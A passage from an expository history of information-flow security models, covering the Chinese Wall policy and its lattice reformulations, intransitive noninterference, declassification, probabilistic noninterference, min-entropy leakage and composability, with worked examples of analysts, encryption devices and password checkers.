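Two permitted flows in succession therefore never move information in a way that axiom 6 would forbid as a single flow, and by induction the same is true of a chain of any length. The theorem still holds, but only because the permitted flows are transitive, which the original proof did not establish.

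It also needs an assumption about timing. Suppose Ann opens a file in Oil-A's dataset for writing while Oil-A is the only company she has read about. She leaves it open, reads Bank-A's plan, and copies a paragraph from the plan into the file. If the system checked axiom 6 only when she opened the file, it would not stop her. A colleague who works for Oil-A and a rival of Bank-A could then read the paragraph.

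The system must therefore check the rule at every write, which is how Capozucca and colleagues understand the original model. They also offer two alternatives that use a second matrix to record who currently has permission to write where. When an analyst with write permission asks to read another company's file, the system either refuses the request or withdraws the permission.

They checked these versions with {log}, a program that reasons automatically about finite sets, and Coq, a proof assistant. {log} verified that no operation leaves anybody with a write permission that the *-property forbids, and it rejected a variant that granted the new read permission and left the old write permission in place. The Coq proof is by induction on the length of a chain of reads and writes, much like the argument above. It doesn't require all the steps in a chain to be possible at once. If Ann writes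 something into a file and then loses permission to write there, others can still read the information and pass it on.

### Who does the sanitizing?

An analyst who advises Oil-A may reasonably want to know how it compares with the rest of the industry, but axiom 2 forbids reading about Oil-B. The model therefore keeps sanitized information in its own dataset, y₀. Axiom 5 makes y₀ the only dataset in its conflict-of-interest class, x₀, so axiom 2 never stops anyone from reading it.

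Brewer and Nash recognised that disguising information works only if there is enough data to prevent readers from working out where it came from. They assumed that such disguise was possible and reported that it had been achieved in practice. With only two oil companies, however, even an average reveals one company's figure to anyone who knows the other's. If the sanitized dataset shows that the two companies plan to drill an average of 50 wells each, and Ben knows that Oil-B plans 40, he can work out that Oil-A plans 60.

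The paper doesn't explain how information gets into the sanitized dataset, and its own rules make this difficult. Take axiom 6 and let b be a sanitized object, so that Y(b) = y₀. The two conditions Y(a) ≠ Y(b) and Y(a) ≠ y₀ are then the same, and the rule becomes:

s may write to the sanitized dataset only if every object that s has accessed and can read is sanitized.

So once Ann has read a single file about Oil-A, she may not write to the sanitized dataset. But nobody can disguise Oil-A's figures without reading them. The rules therefore let people write to the sanitized dataset only if they have read no company information, which leaves them with nothing to sanitize.

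An industry average is even harder to produce, because it requires figures from both Oil-A and Oil-B, and axiom 2 forbids any one person to read both. The person or program that calculates it must therefore be exempt from the read rule as well as the write rule.

Sanitizing therefore needs a trusted step outside the model, similar to Bell and LaPadula's trusted subjects. Somebody has to decide who may perform it, which files they may combine, and how to check that the result is properly disguised. Theorem 4 does not protect against mistakes in this step, because a badly disguised file in the sanitized dataset can flow to everyone in the firm, including the competitor's adviser.

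### Why Bell–LaPadula seemed unable to express the policy

Brewer and Nash claimed that no Bell–LaPadula model could correctly represent their policy. They supported this by trying to translate the policy into Bell–LaPadula's labels and showing what was lost.

Their example has three conflict-of-interest classes, each with three companies. The translation gives each company dataset its own category, from 1 to 9, and gives the sanitized dataset category 0.

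| Conflict-of-interest class | Categories of its companies |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 7 |
| B | 2, 5, 8 |
| C | 3, 6, 9 |

A company's file carries its own category and category 0, and it has a higher classification than a sanitized file. An analyst's clearance should then include category 0 and one company from each class. There are three choices in each class, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations. Management assigns one to each analyst at the outset. For example:

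- User-A gets {0, 1, 2, 3};
- User-B gets {0, 4, 8, 6};
- User-C gets {0, 7, 5, 9}.

Under Bell–LaPadula's rules, no analyst with these clearances can read about two competitors in the same class, and the *-property prevents anyone from copying one company's information into another's files.

Then User-B falls ill, and management wants User-A to take over company 8, which competes with company 2. Changing User-A's clearance to {0, 1, 8, 3} is safe only if User-A has never opened a file about company 2. A manager can check this in User-A's row of the history matrix. The clearance shows only what User-A was allowed to read, and the set of current accesses in Bell and LaPadula's state omits files that User-A has closed.

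The translation also removes the analysts' freedom to choose their clients, because management assigns each analyst one of the 27 combinations in advance. Management could restore that freedom by giving everyone all ten categories, but then an analyst could read about both company 2 and company 8. Brewer and Nash concluded that Bell–LaPadula could represent either the free choice or the mandatory control, but not both.

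This is convincing for fixed clearances, but the 1976 form of Bell and LaPadula's theorem also covers systems whose labels change. A firm could start every analyst with all ten categories and have the system remove categories 5 and 8 from User-A's clearance as soon as User-A opens a file about company 2. Bell and LaPadula had no such rule, so the firm would have to add it. The clearance would then contain the history that the translation lacked, and the ordinary read rule could enforce the wall. Sandhu also rejected the claim, by giving people labels that rise as they read.

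## Whether the Chinese Wall fits a lattice, 1989–2013

Under Brewer and Nash's write rule, an analyst who reads a second client's files can no longer write anything. In *A Lattice Interpretation of the Chinese Wall Policy*, Sandhu (1992) objected that this would turn the firm's computer into a read-only store of confidential information.

Brewer and Nash's English wording of the rule is stricter still, because it forbids an analyst from writing to one company's files if she *can read* unsanitized files about another. Ann, on her first day, can read about any bank, so she may not write about an oil company even if she never opens a bank's file. Sharifi (2013), in *On the Design and Testing of Authorization Systems*, proved that under this wording nobody can write to any client's files unless all the clients belong to one conflict-of-interest class. Brewer and Nash's formal axiom counts only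 files the analyst has already opened, so they probably worded the English version loosely.

Sandhu argued that a write rule is needed to protect against Trojan horses in the analysts' software, but that Brewer and Nash had also applied their rule to the analysts themselves. He called this a "futile attempt" to guard against malicious analysts, because they can always telephone the *Wall Street Journal*.

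### Users, principals and subjects

Sandhu separated three things that Brewer and Nash had treated as one:

- a user is a human being, who has exactly one identity on the system;
- a principal is a user acting in one capacity, which the user chooses when logging in;
- a subject is a running program, which works for one principal and has that principal's permissions.

He adapted the idea of a principal from Saltzer and Schroeder. In his example, Jane Doe works on two projects, Red and Blue, and has a principal for each, plus a third for her personal files. If she logs in for Red, her text editor can open Red's files but not Blue's.

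A Chinese Wall requires each person to have only one identity, because an analyst with two accounts could read Oil-A's files under one name and Oil-B's under the other. The software can't detect this, so the firm's administrators have to prevent it.

These distinctions let the system keep each person's reading history, as Brewer and Nash wanted, but apply the write rule only to programs. Limiting a program to one client's files is tolerable because the analyst can start another program for the next client.

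### Labels with one place per conflict class

Sandhu labelled each file with the companies whose information it contains. A label is a list with one place for each conflict-of-interest class. Each place holds either one company from that class or the symbol ⊥ (read "bottom"), which means the file contains nothing about any company in the class. A label can't name two competitors because they would need the same place.

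Suppose the advisory firm has two oil companies and two banks as clients. The first place in a label can be Oil-A, Oil-B or ⊥, and the second can be Bank-A, Bank-B or ⊥, which gives nine labels. Sandhu added a tenth, SYSHIGH, for any mixture that contains information about competitors.

| What the file contains | Labels |
|---|---|
| information about competitors | SYSHIGH |
| information about two companies | [Oil-A, Bank-A], [Oil-A, Bank-B], [Oil-B, Bank-A], [Oil-B, Bank-B] |
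| information about one company | [Oil-A, ⊥], [Oil-B, ⊥], [⊥, Bank-A], [⊥, Bank-B] |
| public information only | [⊥, ⊥] |

SYSHIGH dominates every label. For the other nine, the rule is:

label X dominates label Y exactly when, in every place, X and Y agree or Y has ⊥.

So [Oil-A, Bank-A] dominates [Oil-A, ⊥], [⊥, Bank-A] and [⊥, ⊥], but not [Oil-B, ⊥].

Two labels are compatible if, wherever they differ, at least one of them has ⊥. The join of compatible labels takes the company from whichever label names one, and the join of incompatible labels is SYSHIGH:

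- join of [Oil-A, ⊥] and [⊥, Bank-A] = [Oil-A, Bank-A];
- join of [Oil-A, ⊥] and [Oil-B, ⊥] = SYSHIGH.

In both pairs, neither label dominates the other. Compatibility shows which of them a firm may combine.

No user or program may hold SYSHIGH, so nobody can read a file with that label. Sandhu remarked that such files might as well not exist. The label is included because any two labels in a lattice must have a join. With ordinary military categories, the four companies would give 16 possible sets, of which seven contain a pair of competitors. Sandhu's lattice replaces those seven with SYSHIGH.

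### One analyst, several sessions

Files, principals and programs have fixed labels, but a user's label can rise. A new analyst starts at [⊥, ⊥]. To read about another company, she asks the system to raise her label. She can log in at any label that hers dominates. For example, an analyst named Ann might read about Oil-A and then about Bank-A.

| Companies Ann has read about | Her own label | Labels at which she can log in |
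|---|---|---|
| none | [⊥, ⊥] | [⊥, ⊥] |
| Oil-A | [Oil-A, ⊥] | [⊥, ⊥], [Oil-A, ⊥] |
| Oil-A and Bank-A | [Oil-A, Bank-A] | [⊥, ⊥], [Oil-A, ⊥], [⊥, Bank-A], [Oil-A, Bank-A] |

If she now asks for Oil-B, the system would have to raise her label to SYSHIGH, so it refuses.

Within a session, Bell and LaPadula's two properties apply to every program she runs. At [Oil-A, ⊥], her programs can read public files and read and write Oil-A's files, but they can't open Bank-A's. She can write a report for the bank by logging in again at [⊥, Bank-A], and post a public notice by logging in at [⊥, ⊥], both of which Brewer and Nash's rule would have prevented.

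She can also compare her two clients by logging in at [Oil-A, Bank-A], where her programs can read both companies' files. Anything those programs write must go into a file with the same label, or into SYSHIGH, where it is lost. Brewer and Nash's model could not store such a comparison because each of its files concerned a single company.

The scheme also handles some cases that the history matrix left open. An analyst who joins from a rival firm should start with a label that reflects what she already knows, although someone still has to determine what that is. A manager can restrict which companies each analyst may add, which would have prevented all five analysts from choosing Oil-A.

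A Trojan horse in Ann's editor can no longer copy Oil-A's plan into Bank-A's file, because no single session allows both reading the plan and writing to that file. Ann herself can still read the plan in one session, remember a figure and type it into Bank-A's file in another. Sandhu accepted this risk, as the military does when it lets cleared officers write unclassified letters.

Sandhu's point about the telephone is a good answer to the worry about malicious analysts but a weaker one to the worry about careless analysts, because Brewer and Nash's rule would have stopped Ann from typing the figure by mistake. Still, a firm whose analysts can't write reports has little to protect, so Sandhu's tradeoff seems better. It assumes that the worker is more trustworthy than the software, which is harder to assume when the worker is a language model.

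### Who was right about Bell–LaPadula

In an October 1992 paper, Sandhu wrote that he had "disputed" Brewer and Nash's claim that no Bell–LaPadula model could correctly represent their policy. But he conceded in a footnote that the original Bell–LaPadula model was inadequate for the policy. His version had to distinguish between users, principals and subjects, and let user labels float upwards. When Sandhu revised the paper that December, he removed the footnote and wrote that he had "refuted" the claim.

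The footnote was more accurate. The wall comes from the rule that raises Ann's label when she asks but refuses to raise it to SYSHIGH, whereas the simple security property and the *-property govern what happens within a session. Her label records which company she has read about in each class, so it is a compressed form of her row in the history matrix. Capozucca and colleagues observe that Sandhu described these label changes only informally and never defined the transitions between states.

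A clearance that rises on request seems similar to System Z. Sandhu replied that in his model, users' labels only go up and files' labels do not change. Users' labels must also stay below SYSHIGH, because otherwise Ann could read everything by repeatedly requesting a higher clearance.

Brewer and Nash were right that fixed clearances can't express the Chinese Wall policy, but the policy does fit a lattice if users' labels can rise, as Sandhu argued. He replaced their write rule with a more permissive one, so he did not reproduce their model. He also thought a system built to the Orange Book's criteria could enforce the wall if its labels were flexible enough, in which case the firm would need only a small addition to an existing machine.

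### When a competitor's competitor is not a competitor

Sandhu's labels depend on dividing companies into separate classes, as Brewer and Nash had done. Lin (1989) had already argued in *Chinese wall security policy* that real conflicts of interest do not always allow this division.

Suppose company A sells only oil, company C sells only gas, and company B sells both. B competes with A and C, but A and C do not compete with each other. A firm that advises all three has no good way to divide them into conflict-of-interest classes.

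| Classes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | A's adviser may not advise C, although they don't compete |
| {A, B} and {C} | one analyst may read about both B and C, which compete |
| {A} and {B, C} | one analyst may read about both A and B, which compete |

The other two arrangements put B in a class of its own, which permits both forbidden combinations. Separate classes work only if conflict is transitive among different companies, and it is not transitive here.

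*Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Gupta, 2009), a master's project that Lin supervised, gives the example of the United States and the United Kingdom, which were each in a cold war with the Soviet Union but not with each other. Capozucca and colleagues report that Lin's view is now mainstream and that a Unix implementation of the policy stores conflicts in a matrix, without requiring them to be transitive. They suspect that Brewer and Nash knew conflicts could be more general and used classes to make the comparison with Bell–LaPadula easier.

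Lin's repair was to give each company its own list of competitors. Fehis, Nouali and Kechadi (2016), in *A New Distributed Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, adopt this arrangement and call the list a conflict-of-interest neighbourhood. No company is on its own list, and if A is on B's list then B is on A's. For the three energy companies:

- A's list is {B};
- B's list is {A, C};
- C's list is {B}.

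An analyst may then read about a company if they have not already read about any company on its list. One analyst can advise A and C, and another can advise B.

Gupta's conclusion that Brewer and Nash's theory "collapses" without transitive conflicts is too strong. The old proof that nobody reads two competitors' files still works with the new read rule. Lin's point doesn't affect the theorem that unsanitized information stays within its own company's dataset, because that theorem doesn't involve classes.

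The staffing theorem does change. If all three energy companies were in one class, the firm would need three analysts, but with competitor lists it needs only two. In general, finding the minimum number of analysts is a graph-colouring problem. Each company is a point in a network, each conflict connects two points, and each analyst is a colour. Connected points must have different colours.

A lattice can represent the three energy companies, although Sandhu's vectors can't. Its labels are the sets of companies that contain no two competitors, plus a forbidden top label, which makes six: { }, {A}, {B}, {C}, {A, C} and the top. The join of two sets is their union if it contains no two competitors, and the top otherwise. The same construction works for any list of conflicts between pairs of companies.

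In a later chapter, *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, Lin sought a formal link between conflict and information flow, and repeated a claim from 1989 that Brewer and Nash's proof had a major flaw. Gupta uses a condition of this kind to decide when companies may share information freely with everyone they do not compete with. The arrangement is safe if no two competitors are linked by a chain of companies in which neighbours do not compete.

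The energy companies meet the condition, since the only chain from A leads to C. The oil companies and banks do not, because information could go from Oil-A to Bank-A and from there to Oil-B. The condition holds only if the companies fall into groups whose members never compete with one another and always compete with every company outside the group. Few firms will have clients like that, so most still need some control over writing.

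### The least a system has to forbid

In 1992 Kessler proposed a different control that relaxed the write rule and let the conflict relation change as the system ran, adding walls to block indirect flows. He proved that no subject could get sensitive information from competitors. According to Sharifi, however, once one subject had written to a file, no other subject could. Two analysts who had read only Oil-A's files therefore couldn't edit the same document, though even Brewer and Nash's rules would have let them.

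Sharifi and Tripunitara (2013), in *Least-restrictive enforcement of the Chinese wall security policy*, asked how little a system could forbid and still maintain the wall. Sharifi's thesis from the same year, which contains the proofs, first defines the policy without mentioning any access rule. Information flows along a chronological chain of reads and writes. Information from two competing companies breaks the policy for subjects if it reaches the same subject, and for objects if it reaches the same object. An enforcement mechanism is least-restrictive if it permits every sequence of actions that does not break the policy.

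Sharifi's mechanism gives each subject and each object a set of companies. A subject's set starts empty, and an object's set starts with its own company. When a subject asks to read or write an object, the system forms the union of their sets.

1. If the union contains two competitors, the system refuses the request.
2. If it does not, the system allows the request. After a read, the union becomes the subject's new set, and after a write it becomes the object's.

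Suppose Ann reads about Oil-A and writes to a file in Bank-A's dataset. Ben, who has read about Oil-B, then tries to read that file.

| Request | Decision | Ann's set | Ben's set | The bank file's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | { } | { } | {Bank-A} |
| Ann reads Oil-A | allowed | {Oil-A} | { } | {Bank-A} |
| Ann writes to the bank file | allowed | {Oil-A} | { } | {Oil-A, Bank-A} |
| Ben reads Oil-B | allowed | {Oil-A} | {Oil-B} | {Oil-A, Bank-A} |
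| Ben reads the bank file | refused | {Oil-A} | {Oil-B} | {Oil-A, Bank-A} |

Brewer and Nash's rule would have blocked Ann's write. Sharifi's mechanism allows it because the write harms nobody unless somebody like Ben reads the result. The mechanism also works with conflicts that aren't transitive, and the time to check a request does not depend on the number of subjects or files.

Sharifi proved that the mechanism is sound, meaning it never permits a violation, and that it is least-restrictive. He also proved that every least-restrictive mechanism has the drawback that one subject's actions can limit what another may do. The proof uses a sequence like the one in the table. The first three requests break no wall, so a least-restrictive mechanism must allow them. It must then refuse Ben's last request, which would give him information about both oil companies. But if Ann had done nothing,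 it would have had to allow the same request.

Sharifi describes this as a possible limitation and notes that it resembles noninterference. It also lets information leak at an advisory firm. Suppose a Trojan horse has used Ann's access to read Oil-A's plan. It writes to the bank file to send a 1 and leaves the file alone to send a 0. A program working for Ben tries to read the file and learns the bit from whether the system refuses. With enough files, the two programs could transmit the whole plan. Denning had warned in 1976 that raising a file's label can send a message in this way.

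Ben never reads anything that came from Oil-A, so this channel doesn't violate the policy as Sharifi defines it. The channel doesn't exist in Sandhu's scheme, because one analyst's reading and writing never changes another's permissions. By Sharifi's theorem, a scheme with that property has to refuse some harmless requests.

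## Permitted leaks, randomness and connected systems, 1984–2009

Most organisations that keep secrets also have to release something derived from them. An advisory firm publishes industry averages, an election authority announces totals but not individual votes, and a login program tells a stranger that a password is wrong. Goguen and Meseguer's 1982 definition of noninterference counts all of these as leaks, because what the public side sees depends on what the secret side does. It also assumes that a machine always responds to the same commands in the same way, and it covers only one machine at a time. Later researchers tried to relax these restrictions without letting real leaks through.

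### Paths through a trusted step

Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages before sending them over a network. Plaintext messages arrive at one side of the device, called Red. A part called Crypto encrypts the body of each message. The header goes through another part, called Bypass, and stays in plaintext because the network's switches have to read it. The far side, called Black, rejoins the header and the encrypted body and sends them out.

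The designer wants nothing to get from Red to Black except through Crypto or Bypass. In the notation where u ⇝ v means "u may interfere with v", the policy is:

- Red ⇝ Crypto and Crypto ⇝ Black;
- Red ⇝ Bypass and Bypass ⇝ Black.

No other interference between different parts is allowed, so Red ⇝ Black does not hold.

Like Sandhu's policy of releasing secrets only through a sanitising program, this one can't be expressed with plain noninterference, because every message that Black sends came from Red. Adding Red ⇝ Black to the policy doesn't help, because Red could then send plaintext straight to Black. Rushby found only one way to interpret the four permissions under the plain definition, which was to treat Crypto and Bypass as each having two isolated halves, one that receives from Red and one that sends to Black. No message from Red would then reach Black.

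The same difficulty arises with declassification, the deliberate release of information to a lower label. Rushby adds a Downgrader to the four military levels. Information may move up freely, but it can move down from Top Secret to Confidential only through the Downgrader. Bell and LaPadula would have made the Downgrader a trusted subject, but that would not record which levels it is supposed to connect.

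Goguen and Meseguer proposed a treatment of such policies in 1982, but it was wrong, and they offered several extensions in 1984. By Rushby's account, Haigh and Young gave the first satisfactory definition in 1986 and 1987. Their definition keeps a forbidden party's action if somebody with permission could have passed its effects on afterwards, and deletes it otherwise.

To apply the definition to a sequence of actions α and an observer v, we go through the actions from last to first and build a set of parties that initially contains only v. If the party that performed an action may interfere with anyone in the set, we keep the action and add that party to the set. Otherwise we delete the action. Rushby calls the resulting sequence ipurge(α, v). The system is secure if it meets the 1982 condition with ipurge in place of purge, meaning that the observer's next output is the same after α as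 after ipurge(α, v).

Suppose that Red receives message 1, Crypto encrypts what has arrived, and Red receives message 2. Black then sends whatever is ready.

| Action, from last to first | May its party interfere with anyone in the set? | Decision | Set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | {Black} |
| Red receives message 2 | no | delete | {Black} |
| Crypto encrypts | yes, with Black | keep | {Black, Crypto} |
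| Red receives message 1 | yes, with Crypto | keep | {Black, Crypto, Red} |

Black's output may therefore depend on message 1, because Crypto acted after it arrived, but must be the same as if message 2 had never arrived. The ordinary purge would have deleted both messages and left Crypto with nothing to encrypt, so a correctly working device would have failed the test.

The definition restricts only the route information takes. If Bypass copied the whole body of a message into the header, the device would still satisfy the policy, even though the plaintext would go out on the network. Rushby notes that specifying what Crypto and Bypass must do is a separate problem.

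### Proving that nothing goes round the step

Rushby needed to change only one of the three unwinding conditions, step consistency. Two states that look the same to an observer must still look the same to that observer after an action, but now only if they also looked the same to the party that acted. Crypto may therefore pass to Black a difference that Crypto could see.

Rushby thought that Haigh and Young had the right definition but the wrong proof method. In his counterexample, two parties each set a register, a third adds the registers and stores the total, and a fourth reads the total. The policy allows this. Their method kept the ordinary condition that the change in the total must depend only on what the fourth party can see. Letting the fourth party see the two registers would satisfy this condition, but the method could then no longer distinguish this system from one in which the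 fourth party reads the registers directly. Rushby had a computer check the proof of his own theorem.

His result also simplified the access rules by dropping the earlier theorem's requirement that, whenever u ⇝ v, v must be able to observe everything u can. That requirement would have given Black access to Red's plaintext. The only remaining condition on the access table is that u ⇝ v must hold whenever u may alter an object that v may observe. A designer can therefore enforce a policy of permitted paths with an ordinary table of who may read and write what.

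W. E. Boebert and R. Y. Kain had already proposed tables of this kind in *A Practical Alternative to Hierarchical Integrity Policies*, which NIST, the US standards institute, reprinted with the report of the 1987 integrity workshop. Their scheme, type enforcement, gives every program and file a type, and the table lists which types of program may read or write which types of file. One use is an assured pipeline, in which data must pass through a given step before it can reach the next.

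The *Handbook of Information Security Management* gives the example of printing secrecy labels on documents. A designer could add labelling to the printer driver, but the driver is a large program, and it would be hard to prove that it always prints the right label. The alternative is a small program that only adds labels, with a table that keeps data from reaching the driver by any other route. People can check the small program completely and leave the driver as it is.

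*Security Anti-Pattern* (2008), a blog post about the SELinux access controls for Linux, describes a pipeline for transferring files between networks. The receiving program may write to a virus scanner but not read from it, and the scanner may write to the sending program. The post argues that Bell–LaPadula is the wrong model for this pipeline because the programs would have to be exempt from its rules, which makes the rules pointless, and because neither network is higher than the other if they belong to two allied countries.

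A pipeline still needs a trusted program in the middle, as Bell and LaPadula's model did. The table improves on that model by limiting where the program's input comes from and where its output goes, so a mistake in the labelling program can't send a document anywhere except to the printer.

### Information that no intermediary had

Haigh and Young's definition also lets through some information that nobody meant to release, as van der Meyden argued in *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* (2007) and elsewhere. Suppose Ann and Ben, the two analysts at the advisory firm, each submit a report to a different release officer. Neither officer can see the other's work, and both pass their reports to Cath, who publishes them.

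Going backwards from Cath, we keep the officers' actions because the officers may interfere with her, and the analysts' actions because the analysts may interfere with the officers. All four actions stay in their original order, so the definition allows Cath's screen to show whether Ann or Ben submitted first, for example through a serial number that the machine adds without the officers' knowledge. Neither officer knew the order, so neither could have decided to release it.

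Van der Meyden's replacement, TA-security, sets a limit on what each party may know at each point. When somebody acts, everyone they may interfere with may learn only that the action took place and whatever the actor was allowed to know at that moment. If two sequences of actions give Cath the same limit, she must see the same thing after both. Her limit is the same whichever analyst submits first, so the serial number violates TA-security.

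He also defined a stricter property, TO-security, under which intermediaries can pass on only what they have actually observed. This is perhaps closer to what people expect of a release officer, who should not release a file unread. But Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues showed in *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference* that no algorithm can decide, for every finite-state system, whether it has this property. An algorithm can check TA-security and Haigh and Young's definition in time polynomial in the size of the system. TA-security therefore seems the better choice in practice. However, *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* reports that two later definitions for changing policies generalised Rushby's purge and so inherited its weakness.

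### Four questions about a release

By the 2000s there were many definitions of acceptable declassification, and it was often unclear how they were related. In *Declassification* (2009), Sabelfeld and Sands sorted them by what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when it happens.

A policy can specify what a program may reveal by grouping secrets that the public must not be able to tell apart. If a program may reveal only whether a secret number is odd or even, then 4 and 10 must produce the same public output, but 4 and 7 may produce different outputs. Plain noninterference is the special case in which all secrets belong to one group.

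A policy that limits only "what" is released is not enough if an attacker controls the release. Sabelfeld and Sands imagine a shop that may record up to four digits of a customer's credit card number at each purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits asks for different ones each time and soon has the whole number. Policies about "who" controls the release try to prevent this. One of them, robust declassification, requires that an attacker who can interfere with the program learn no more than one who only watches it.

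Policies about "where" name the levels through which information must pass or the lines of code that may release it. Rushby's policies for the encryption device and the Downgrader are of this kind, so they do not limit how much information gets out. Policies about "when" may require that a customer pay before receiving a software key, or that recovering a secret take an attacker an impractical amount of computation.

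Encryption shows why the kind of policy matters. Suppose a "what" policy allows a program to publish the encrypted form of a secret, and different secrets always have different encrypted forms. Then no two secrets belong to the same group, so the policy doesn't restrict the output at all. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that under one such definition, delimited release, the program may then publish the secret itself, because the definition doesn't account for how hard the encryption is to reverse. For the encryption device, the designer needs a rule about where the plaintext may go.

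### When the machine behaves randomly

All these comparisons assume that a machine always gives the same output after the same sequence of actions. If the machine makes random choices, two runs can differ even when no information has leaked. David Sutherland's nondeducibility model of 1986 therefore defines security by what an observer can rule out. In the notation of McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990), let H be a possible sequence of secret inputs and L a possible sequence of public inputs and outputs. The system is secure if p(H | L) > 0 for every such pair, meaning that any possible sequence of secret inputs could still have occurred, whatever the observer sees.

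This can hold for a machine that leaks secrets. McLean describes one that, on command, prints either something a secret user typed earlier or a random string. Suppose the secret is one of 1,024 equally likely passwords, and the machine prints it half the time and a random one of the 1,024 otherwise. Cath can't rule out any password, but she can be just over 50 percent sure that the one she sees is the secret.

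Wittbold and Johnson found a different gap in 1990, as van der Meyden and Zhang (2008) report in *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference*. A secret user who reacts to what the machine does may be able to control what the public side sees. Suppose a machine shows Ann, the secret user, a random bit in each round, she enters a bit of her own, and the machine tells Cath, the public user, whether the two are equal. Cath can't deduce what Ann typed, because either bit is compatible with either answer. But Ann sees the random bit first, so she can choose which answer Cath gets and send her one bit per round. Wittbold and Johnson's stronger definition requires that the public side have the same possible observations whatever strategy the secret side follows.

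Probabilistic noninterference compares how likely the observations are. McLean proposed a condition of this kind:

p(Lₜ | H and L) = p(Lₜ | L).

Here Lₜ is what the public side sees at time t, and H and L are everything that happened on the secret and public sides before then. Given the public history, the secret history must not change the probability of Lₜ. The machine that prints passwords fails this test because a password is far more likely to appear if it is the real one.

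McLean warned that a statistical connection between secret and public data is not always a leak. A leak requires the secret data to influence the public data, and probabilities alone don't always show whether it did. He imagined a system that copies each public entry into a secret audit file before writing it to the public file, so that a crash can't destroy the record. The audit file then predicts the public file perfectly, although no secret has influenced anything public. He argued that his condition might handle this case, because the earlier public history may already determine the entry, but he left open whether it would handle more elaborate ones.

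### Leakage in bits

A password checker has to leak something, since even a rejection rules out one password. If designers can't require zero leakage, they need a way to tell small leaks from large ones. The usual approach starts from a simple equation:

information leaked = initial uncertainty − remaining uncertainty.

Researchers had mostly measured uncertainty with Shannon entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a value in the most efficient code. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), Smith proposed min-entropy instead. If V is an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try, the min-entropy is log₂(1/V).

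Take a checker that accepts exactly one of 1,024 equally likely passwords, and an attacker who tries one of them.

| | Shannon entropy | Min-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the guess | log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits | log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits |
| After the checker's answer | (1,023/1,024) × log₂ 1,023 ≈ 9.989 bits | log₂ 512 = 9 bits |
| Leakage | about 0.011 bits | 1 bit |

For the Shannon figure, the checker rejects the guess with probability 1,023/1,024, which leaves 1,023 equally likely passwords. If it accepts, no uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty, weighted by the probability of each case, is about 9.989 bits.

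To calculate min-entropy, we need the attacker's chance of guessing the password after hearing the answer. The checker accepts with probability 1/1,024, and the attacker then knows the password. It rejects with probability 1,023/1,024, and the attacker's best remaining guess is then right with probability 1/1,023. The overall chance is 1/1,024 + 1/1,024 = 1/512.

The 0.011 bits is the average fall in an attacker's uncertainty, which is tiny because the answer is nearly always a rejection. The 1 bit means that the answer doubles the attacker's chance of naming the password, from 1 in 1,024 to 2 in 1,024. With a million passwords, the chance would still double, so the figure would still be 1 bit. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that Shannon's average suits a channel that people use many times, whereas an attacker may see only one output.

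Smith objects that Shannon entropy can rank two programs in the wrong order. Suppose the secret is a random 64-bit number. One program outputs the secret if it is divisible by 8 and 1 otherwise. The other always outputs the secret's last nine bits.

| | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of naming the secret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything one time in eight | about 8.2 bits | about 61 bits | slightly over 1 in 8 |
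| Always publishes nine bits | 9 bits | 9 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |

The program that always publishes nine bits leaks slightly more by Shannon's measure, although it leaves the secret practically impossible to guess. The other program reveals the whole secret an eighth of the time. Smith's measure is clearly better for anyone worried about a single correct guess.

It still gives different risks the same value. A program that always hides the last three bits and publishes the other 61 also leaks 61 bits. It never reveals the whole secret, but an attacker who is allowed eight guesses is sure to find it. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the program that publishes everything one time in eight may be more dangerous, because the attacker can wait until it publishes the secret before guessing.

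We also can't always predict the effect of several questions from the leakage of each. Smith compares asking "is the password g?" with asking "is it at least g?", for passwords numbered in order. Each question has two possible answers and leaks 1 bit. Ten well-chosen questions of the second kind identify one password out of 1,024, because each halves the remaining possibilities, but after ten of the first kind the attacker has only an 11 in 1,024 chance of guessing the password.

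Later researchers let the analyst specify what an attacker gains from each guess, for instance by giving credit for a guess that is partly right. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* cites a theorem that, under any such scoring, the greatest leakage over all probability distributions of the secret is at most the greatest min-entropy leakage. The analyst can therefore use min-entropy to set an upper limit on leakage without knowing exactly what the attacker wants.

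Measuring a leak is also harder than detecting one. Two runs with different secrets and different public outputs are enough to show that a program violates noninterference. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2010), in *Quantitative Information Flow*, proved that no fixed number of runs is always enough to refute the claim that one program leaks no more than another when secrets are equally likely and leaks are measured by Shannon entropy or min-entropy. If the claim covers every probability distribution of the secret, two runs of each program are enough to refute it.

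### Secure parts, insecure whole

In 1987 Daryl McCullough published a definition of security for machines that make random choices, and found that connecting two machines that each met the definition could produce a system that did not. The definition is now called generalized noninterference. It requires that if secret inputs are added to or removed from any possible run, there is another possible run with the changed inputs that looks the same to the public side, though its secret outputs may differ.

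Two counting machines show how such a system can leak. Each machine receives secret messages and sends secret messages of its own at random times. It counts everything it has received or sent. When Cath gives a stop signal, the machine shows her whether the count is odd or even.

Each machine satisfies the definition on its own. If Ann had entered one more message, the machine might have sent one more, and the count would still have been even. Cath learns nothing about Ann's messages because she doesn't know how many the machine sent.

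The machines are now connected so that each receives what the other sends, and Cath's stop signal reaches both at once. Every message between them adds one to both counts, but only the first machine also counts what Ann enters from outside. In this example, five messages have passed between them.

| Messages from Ann | First machine's count | Second machine's count | What Cath is told |
|---|---|---|---|
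| 0 | 5 | 5 | odd, odd |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | even, odd |

The two reports differ exactly when Ann has entered an odd number of messages, however many have passed between the machines. A Trojan horse in Ann's software can therefore send Cath a bit. The random messages hid Ann's input only while Cath had no other information about them, and the second machine now gives her that information.

McLean records that McCullough rejected generalized noninterference for this reason and adopted a stronger property, restrictiveness. Connecting two restrictive machines produces a restrictive system. Van der Meyden and Zhang explain that restrictiveness uses a form of unwinding. Roughly, a secret input must leave the machine in a state that looks the same to the public side as before. States that look the same to the public side must also be able to produce the same public outputs from then on.

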